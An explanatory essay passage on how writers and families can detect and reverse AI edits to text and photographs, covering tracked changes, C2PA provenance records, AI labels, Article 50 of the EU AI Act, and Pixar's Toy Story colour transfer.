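Writers have had tools for reviewing and reversing edits for decades. Tracked changes mark each insertion and deletion, so the author can accept or reject them one at a time. Version history, which many online editors keep automatically, lets the author restore an earlier version of the whole document. Even when a chatbot returns only a clean new version, a word processor can compare it with the old one and mark the differences.

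Tracked changes are most useful when there are few of them. If a tool proposes changing "wor" to "was" in the Yorkshire grandmother's letter, the writer can reject the change with one click and keep her accent. If it rewrites every sentence of a chapter, the marked copy is hard to read. A deleted "perhaps" is still marked, but the writer may overlook it among two hundred changes of phrasing, as the AI judges in Kaliutau's experiment often did.

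Markup also tends to disappear once the writer accepts the changes, so readers of the finished chapter see clean text. That is normal for the writer's own draft, where readers don't need to know about each comma, but a guessed word in a quotation from the grandmother should keep its square brackets.

A list of changes can be sorted by importance. "I changed your conclusion in paragraph four and corrected 31 spelling mistakes" is much quicker to check than a page of markup. But if the model writes the list, it may leave out the changes it made by accident, which the user most needs to know about. Software that compares the original and edited files won't miss any changes to the wording, but it can't reliably rank deleting "not" above deleting "very". A tool could use the comparison to find every change and the model to group the changes, with each item linked to its place in the text.

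### Provenance records

These methods help the person who makes the edit, while a provenance record is meant to inform whoever receives the file later. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Companies often present the standard to the public as Content Credentials.

Software that follows the standard attaches a record to the file, listing actions such as opening, cropping or adjusting colour. The record can name the program and state whether it used generative AI. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The software signs the record digitally. If someone later alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches the file, and a checking program can detect the mismatch.

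When a second program edits the result, it can list the earlier file as an ingredient and keep its record. A relative could then learn that one program scanned the portrait, another corrected the contrast and a third filled the corner with a generative model. The standard also allows but doesn't require software to mark which region an action affected. If an entry contained only the word "edited", the relative couldn't tell whether the tool had changed the father's hand or the daughter's face.

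The record can make an edit visible, but usually not reversible, because it usually doesn't contain the full original. A signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the colour of the dress is right. A missing record proves nothing, because most old scans never had one.

Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot makes a new file without them, and many websites and messaging apps discard attached data when they compress a picture. Some companies add an invisible watermark that can be used to find a stored copy of the record, but heavy editing can damage the watermark. Even when a record survives, platforms may not show it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open.

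### "Made with AI" and "edited with AI"

Labels for enhanced media have to distinguish repaired photographs from invented ones. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets data standards for news pictures, publishes terms that C2PA records can use. It has separate terms for pictures digitised from a print, created with generative AI, edited with generative AI, and given minor corrections by an algorithm. A family portrait with dust removed and contrast corrected would fit the last term. One with a hand added by AI would count as edited with generative AI, but so would one with every face replaced. The term is therefore too broad for relatives to know what to distrust.

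The wording of an AI label matters, as Meta found in 2024. Facebook and Instagram were putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata showed the use of AI tools, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after slight retouching. Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July. In September, it moved the label into a menu on pictures that had been edited rather than generated with AI. This was fairer to photographers but made the label easier for viewers to miss.

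### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. A watermark or an attached record could meet this requirement without being visible to viewers.

The duty has an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, and semantics here means what the material conveys. The exception applies "to the extent" that a system works in these ways, so an app may have to mark the results of one feature but not another.

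The Act separately requires deployers who publish deep fakes to disclose the alteration clearly, although the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or fictional works. It defines deep fakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

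Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. The European Commission has also worked on guidelines and a voluntary code of practice for marking and labelling. The code's first draft, from December 2025, proposed separating fully AI-generated content from content made by people with AI assistance, which is close to the distinction Meta's first label did not make.

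The four versions of the portrait show where the exception is clear and where it isn't:

| Version of the portrait | Does the provider probably have to mark it? |
|---|---|
| Dust removed and contrast corrected | No, this is standard editing |
| Missing corner filled, with a new hand | Unclear |
| Face sharpened and picture colourised | Probably, because the face and colours are new |
| Clothes, backdrop and expressions restyled | Yes |

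Filling a torn corner has been an ordinary retouching job for a century, which favours applying the exception. But adding a wedding ring gives relatives information about the father that wasn't in the scan, which arguably alters the semantics even though the ring takes up few pixels. A cautious provider would mark the picture. In writing, correcting commas is plainly standard editing, but reversing a student's conclusion changes the meaning substantially, even if it takes only a few words.

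The user who sends the portrait to cousins has no duty under Article 50, because the Act doesn't treat someone acting privately as a deployer. A magazine that published the picture might have one, but the definition doesn't make clear whether a sharpened face of someone long dead resembles an "existing" person. If the duty applies, the magazine would only have to disclose that the picture is artificial or manipulated. It wouldn't have to state that the hand is a guess or keep the scan.

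### Does keeping the original make an edit harmless?

Owners and restorers sometimes defend a bold new version by saying that the original is safe. *Star Wars* shows that an owner can deliberately keep an earlier version from the public. *Toy Story* (1995) lost its original look even though Pixar still had the digital images and nobody had set out to improve them.

Pixar made *Toy Story* on computers but had to print every frame on 35 mm film, because cinemas couldn't show digital files. The artists therefore chose colours that would look right after printing. Animation Obsessive's *The 'Toy Story' You Remember* (2025) quotes the art director, Ralph Eggleston, who explained that greens darken quickly on film while reds stay fairly true, and that some oranges look terrible on a monitor but great on film. The first home releases were made from the 35 mm version. In the early 2000s Pixar made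 a new transfer directly from its digital files, and later releases mostly did the same.

Pixar's digital version of *Toy Story* was sharp and free of grain, but it showed colours that the artists had expected 35 mm film to change. Animation Obsessive describes "searing greens" on Disney+ that should have been darker, and a newer Blu-ray that is closer to the original but colder. It calls the version audiences saw in 1995 "barely available". In July 2026, people were comparing the digital version with a scan of a 35 mm print (Foley, *People are comparing Pixar's digital Toy Story with a scan*, 2026). They could do this only because a print had survived and someone had scanned it.

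Some people deny that anything went wrong. In *Why Disney Renaissance Movies Look Different on Streaming*, Walsh (2026) discusses hand-drawn Disney films such as *Mulan*, which went through a similar process, and argues that the digital version always existed and that sometimes a work has no "correct" version. Pixar's John Lasseter called the digital transfer of the studio's next film, *A Bug's Life*, "a real pure version of our movie". Walsh is right that streaming didn't alter the files. But Eggleston's team had picked some of those greens because they would look different in a cinema, so the unprinted file doesn't show them as the team intended.

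The scan isn't a perfect record either. Animation Obsessive acknowledges that colours varied slightly between prints and changed over the years, and that scans have their own problems. It compared scans of *Toy Story* with a 1990s LaserDisc and View-Master stills. The Harvard team did much the same with its slides, colour card and spare panel, checking several imperfect records against each other.

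No AI tool caused this, but an AI-enhanced version could have taken over just as easily. Keeping the original makes it possible to go back, but it doesn't help an audience that has only seen the replacement. It also matters which original someone keeps. Pixar's files were intact, but the look audiences remembered depended on film prints that few people could watch.

The same thing can happen to a family picture. Suppose the user sends the sharpened portrait to twelve relatives and keeps the scan on a laptop. If the laptop fails and the print has been lost, the family has up to twelve copies of an invented face and none of the blurred original. Sending the scan with the enhanced picture would prevent this and take almost no effort. A caption inside the image, such as "face and left hand reconstructed", would survive a screenshot, unlike a C2PA record.

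### Do people look at the changes?

Being able to reverse an edit helps only if someone notices a change they want to undo, and people can miss large changes in a picture. In 1997 the psychologist Ronald Rensink and colleagues repeatedly switched between two versions of a photograph, with a brief blank screen in between. People often took many switches to find a substantial difference, such as a missing aircraft engine. Without the blank screen, they noticed the change almost at once. A photo app that flips instantly between "before" and "after" in the same position should therefore make changes easier to notice than one that shows them on separate screens. Someone admiring a restored portrait may miss even more than the people in the study, because they probably aren't searching for a change.

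The evidence about text is less direct. Writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues usually left the AI version of their opinion unedited, but some may have read every word and liked it. They also judged a whole new paragraph rather than accepting or rejecting marked changes. Markup might have drawn their attention to a claim the AI had made stronger, but it could also have encouraged them to accept all the changes at once.

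People may read a label and still not act on it, just as the warning about a default had little effect in the study by Loewenstein and colleagues. An "AI info" label gives viewers even less to act on, because it doesn't show which part of the picture to doubt.

A tool can reduce the effort by showing people fewer changes to check. For the portrait, it could apply the dust removal without asking, then show the daughter's original and edited faces at the same size and ask whether to keep the edit. For a chapter, it could put the three sentences whose claims had changed at the top of the list, above the spelling corrections. The user might still approve a wrong face, especially if nobody alive remembers the right one, but would at least know that the software had generated it.
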